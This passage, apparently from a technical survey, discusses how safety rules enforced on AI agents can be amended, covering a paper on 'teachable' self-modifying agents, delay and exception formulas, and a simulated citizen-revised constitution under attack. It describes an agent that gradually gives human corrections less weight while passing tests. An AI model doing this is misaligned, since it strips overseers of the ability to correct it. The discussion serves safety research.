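If nobody can correct a rule, its mistakes do harm for as long as it is in force. Staff may also look for a way around it. A hospital that can't relax the spreader rule might switch off the whole enforcer to get patients treated, which would also remove the protection against overdoses. A rule that people can amend may therefore protect patients better than one they can only disable.

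In their position paper *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) raise a similar concern about self-modifying agents, which can change how they learn. They argue that such an agent must behave acceptably now and also remain correctable later. They call an agent "teachable" if new information from people can still change its beliefs and decisions after any self-modification it is allowed to make.

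An agent could gradually stop learning from human corrections without openly resisting them. Suppose it learns from both corrections and rewards for completed tasks, and following the corrections tends to lower its reward. If it can adjust its own learning rule, it may give corrections less and less weight while still doing its tasks well and passing familiar tests.

The paper's experimental evidence for this is weak. In a small artificial classification task, the researchers stopped training one model at a fixed limit and trained another beyond it. The two models were almost equally accurate, at 91.7 and 91.5 per cent. An identical correction then improved the first model's score on new examples by 0.0050 and the second's by 0.0044. The reported spread was more than 0.003 for each, so the difference may be due to chance. Neither model modified itself, so the experiment did not test the main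 claim directly.

The argument is about learning systems, and a locked rule that sits outside an agent does not by itself make the agent harder to teach. Wang and colleagues accept that hard constraints are often the safest protection against immediate damage. Their objection applies most clearly to rules that restrict correction. For example, a rule that forbids any change to an agent's goals would stop an attacker from altering them, but would also stop the operator from fixing a badly chosen goal.

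Defenders of entrenchment can cite part of the same paper in reply. Wang and colleagues want a check, kept out of the agent's reach, that rejects any self-modification that makes the agent too hard to correct. This check needs strong protection so that people can still correct everything else. The operator's authority to shut down Ouroboros, the self-modifying coding agent in Section 7, is a protected rule of this kind.

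The paper also proposes ways to test correctability. Developers could apply a fixed set of corrections and measure how much the agent's behaviour changes, or see whether the agent can unlearn a behaviour from a limited number of examples. An operator could similarly test an amendment procedure by asking the keyholders to install a harmless revision and timing them. The drill could reveal a lost key before it is needed for an urgent repair.

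### What a revision does to existing proofs

A safety argument usually needs to establish that the system obeys the rule and that obeying the rule prevents the harm. Revising the rule affects these two proofs differently:

| Revision | Proof that the system obeys the rule | Proof that the rule prevents the harm |
|---|---|---|
| weaker rule | still holds if the system stays the same | needs repeating |
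| stronger rule | needs repeating | still holds |
| neither weaker nor stronger | needs repeating | needs repeating |

For example, a machine that keeps the spreader in throughout X-ray mode also obeys the weaker rule. But the hospital weakens the rule because it wants the machine to behave differently, and the altered machine needs a new proof. Weakening a rule can therefore require redoing both proofs.

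Even a rule that never changes may be easy to verify only because it covers little. The weaker spreader rule has three terms and needs no memory of earlier events, so its checker is a few lines of code, but it does not ensure that the dose is correct or the right patient is on the table. "The dose must suit the patient" covers more, but it depends on medical judgement, and a proof about the formula cannot detect a bad judgement. "The dose must not exceed the prescription" is a compromise that software can check against a record, but it will not catch a wrong prescription.

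The choice of logic involves a similar trade-off. Constructing a controller from an unrestricted LTL specification can take time doubly exponential in the specification's length, while for GR(1), a restricted fragment of LTL, the time is polynomial in the size of the game between system and environment.

The drawback is that GR(1) cannot express some useful revisions. In an example from the paper on adapting GR(1) specifications, a designer can repair a failed assumption by assuming either that a or b always holds, or that a holds again and again. A cautious designer might want to assume only that at least one of these statements is true, but GR(1) cannot express that. The designer has to choose one of them or use a logic that makes verification harder.

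### Delays, exceptions and expiry dates

An operator can make a rule changeable but slow to change. This formula requires at least seven days between the approval of a new version and its activation:

G(change(r) → (¬withdrawn(r) S[7 days, ∞) approved(r)))

The approval must be at least seven days old, and nobody may have withdrawn it since.

Delaying an approved change gives honest keyholders time to notice a forged or mistaken approval. If they had a 30 per cent chance of discovering it each day, the chance of missing it for a whole week would be 0.7⁷, or about 8 per cent. But a week's delay also holds up urgent repairs. The operator could let changes that strengthen a rule take effect at once, as Progent does (Section 8), but have them lapse unless the approvers confirm them within the week.

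For urgent single cases, an operator can allow exceptions without changing the rule for everyone else:

G(refund → ((¬logout S verified) ∨ exception))

The term "exception" should be true only for a specific payment that an authorised person has approved, with the reason recorded in the log. As with the approvals in Section 3, the agent must not be able to create this log entry itself.

Somebody also has to review each exception afterwards, for example within 48 hours. The enforcer cannot force anyone to do the review, but it can refuse new exceptions while a review is overdue. Many similar exceptions may mean that the rule is wrong or that staff are using exceptions to avoid it, and the reviewers have to find out which. Some rules probably need no exceptions. It is hard to imagine an emergency in which firing the X-ray beam without the spreader would help a patient.

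An expiry date is safer on a temporary weakening of a rule than on the rule itself, because a forgotten renewal then restores the stricter rule instead of leaving the system without one. For example, a shop could extend its answer deadline from five steps to ten for December, and the five-step limit would return in January without another decision. Requests made in December could keep the ten-step deadline if the governor treats open obligations as Lanotte's does. Repeated renewals can make a temporary weakening permanent, so the amendment rule should limit how often anyone can renew it.

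Expiry would also keep mistakes from becoming permanent under a governor that only allows rules to be strengthened. A one-step deadline entered by mistake, for example, would last a month instead of forever. The governor would have to treat the return to the earlier rule as part of the original approval, even though this weakens the current rule.

### Living constitutions

In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure for regularly revising the plain-text principles that developers use to train AI models. The proposal is meant for publicly backed national models, with Denmark as the example. It faces a similar conflict, because the text no longer constrains anyone if it changes too easily and stops representing the society it was written for if it is too rigid. However, the principles are not temporal-logic formulas, and the proposal includes no enforcer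 for them.

Their answer is to keep basic commitments, such as human rights, relatively fixed and to revise the other provisions repeatedly. Citizens propose provisions, and a committee gives each accepted one a status:

- Settled: the committee has reached agreement.
- Contested: informed people still disagree about values, and the disagreement follows social groups. The document then records the main version and the minority versions, with their supporters and reasons.
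- Underdetermined: the document deliberately leaves the question open, for example because the law differs between countries.

Recording rejected versions could also help with temporal-logic rules. The mine's operators could keep the rejected pump rule on file with the arguments for it, so that they would have an alternative to consider if they later bought an explosion-proof pump. But an enforcer, unlike a plain-text constitution, needs one definite rule for each situation.

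Beltoft and colleagues tested the procedure in a simulation with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50. They varied the share of citizens who were bad actors and ran each setting 30 times. A run passed if at least 90 per cent of the provisions in the final document were harmless.

| Attack | Largest share of bad actors at which at least 95% of runs passed |
|---|---|
| proposing harmful provisions | 55% |
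| half the bad actors using each attack | 65% |
| flooding the committee with false claims of disagreement | 80% |

These thresholds depend heavily on who sits on the committee. The simulation gave half the seats to developers, all assumed to be honest, and filled the rest with citizens drawn by lot. Honest members voted for a harmful provision 15 per cent of the time, and bad members 95 per cent of the time. If bad members hold a share x of the seats, a harmful provision gets half the votes on average when:

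0.95x + 0.15(1 − x) = 0.5

This gives x ≈ 0.44. With half the seats reserved for honest developers, bad members reach that share of the committee when about 88 per cent of citizens are bad actors. Without reserved seats, 44 per cent of citizens would be enough. Some runs fail earlier because the simulation draws the committee only once, and an unlucky draw affects the whole run.

In the simulation, the results also depended heavily on how many seats were reserved for developers. Beltoft and colleagues pooled all the runs that had a mixed attack and in which at least 75 per cent of citizens were bad actors. The median share of harmless provisions was 100 per cent with three-quarters of the seats reserved, 58 per cent with half reserved, and zero with a quarter or none. The safeguard therefore relies on trusting the developers, and each seat reserved for them reduces the citizens' power.

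Limited capacity caused a backlog even without bad actors. The committee could handle 20 items per round. After 100 rounds, an average of 465 items were still waiting, and only 77 per cent of the harmless proposals had entered the document. A procedure that allows revision can therefore still be slow to make corrections.

The simulated committee cannot remove a provision once it is in the document, although the provision's status can change. The results therefore measure how well the procedure keeps harmful provisions out, but they don't show how well it corrects mistakes already in the document.

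### Five regimes compared

An operator can use different regimes for different rules, such as a strict one for the operator's power to shut down the agent and a looser one for response deadlines. The table assumes that the governor works correctly and that nobody can bypass it.

| Regime | What engineers can prove | What people can repair | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| unchangeable | the original rule stays in force while the governor runs | nothing, unless they replace the governor | a mistake persists until someone switches off the whole system |
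| several approvals | every new version has the required approvals | anything the approvers agree on | the same deception misleads several approvers, or too few are available for an urgent repair |
| strengthening only | every version forbids everything the original forbade | gaps that let harmful actions through | the rules become so strict that they block ordinary work |
| protected core with tests | every version keeps the core, and the tests have a limited chance of accepting an inadequate revision | the adaptive part, within fixed limits | the core itself is wrong, or a good revision waits too long for evidence about rare cases |
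| freely editable | the enforcer applies whatever rule is current | anything, immediately | someone weakens the rule when it gets in the way, and the monitor reports full compliance |
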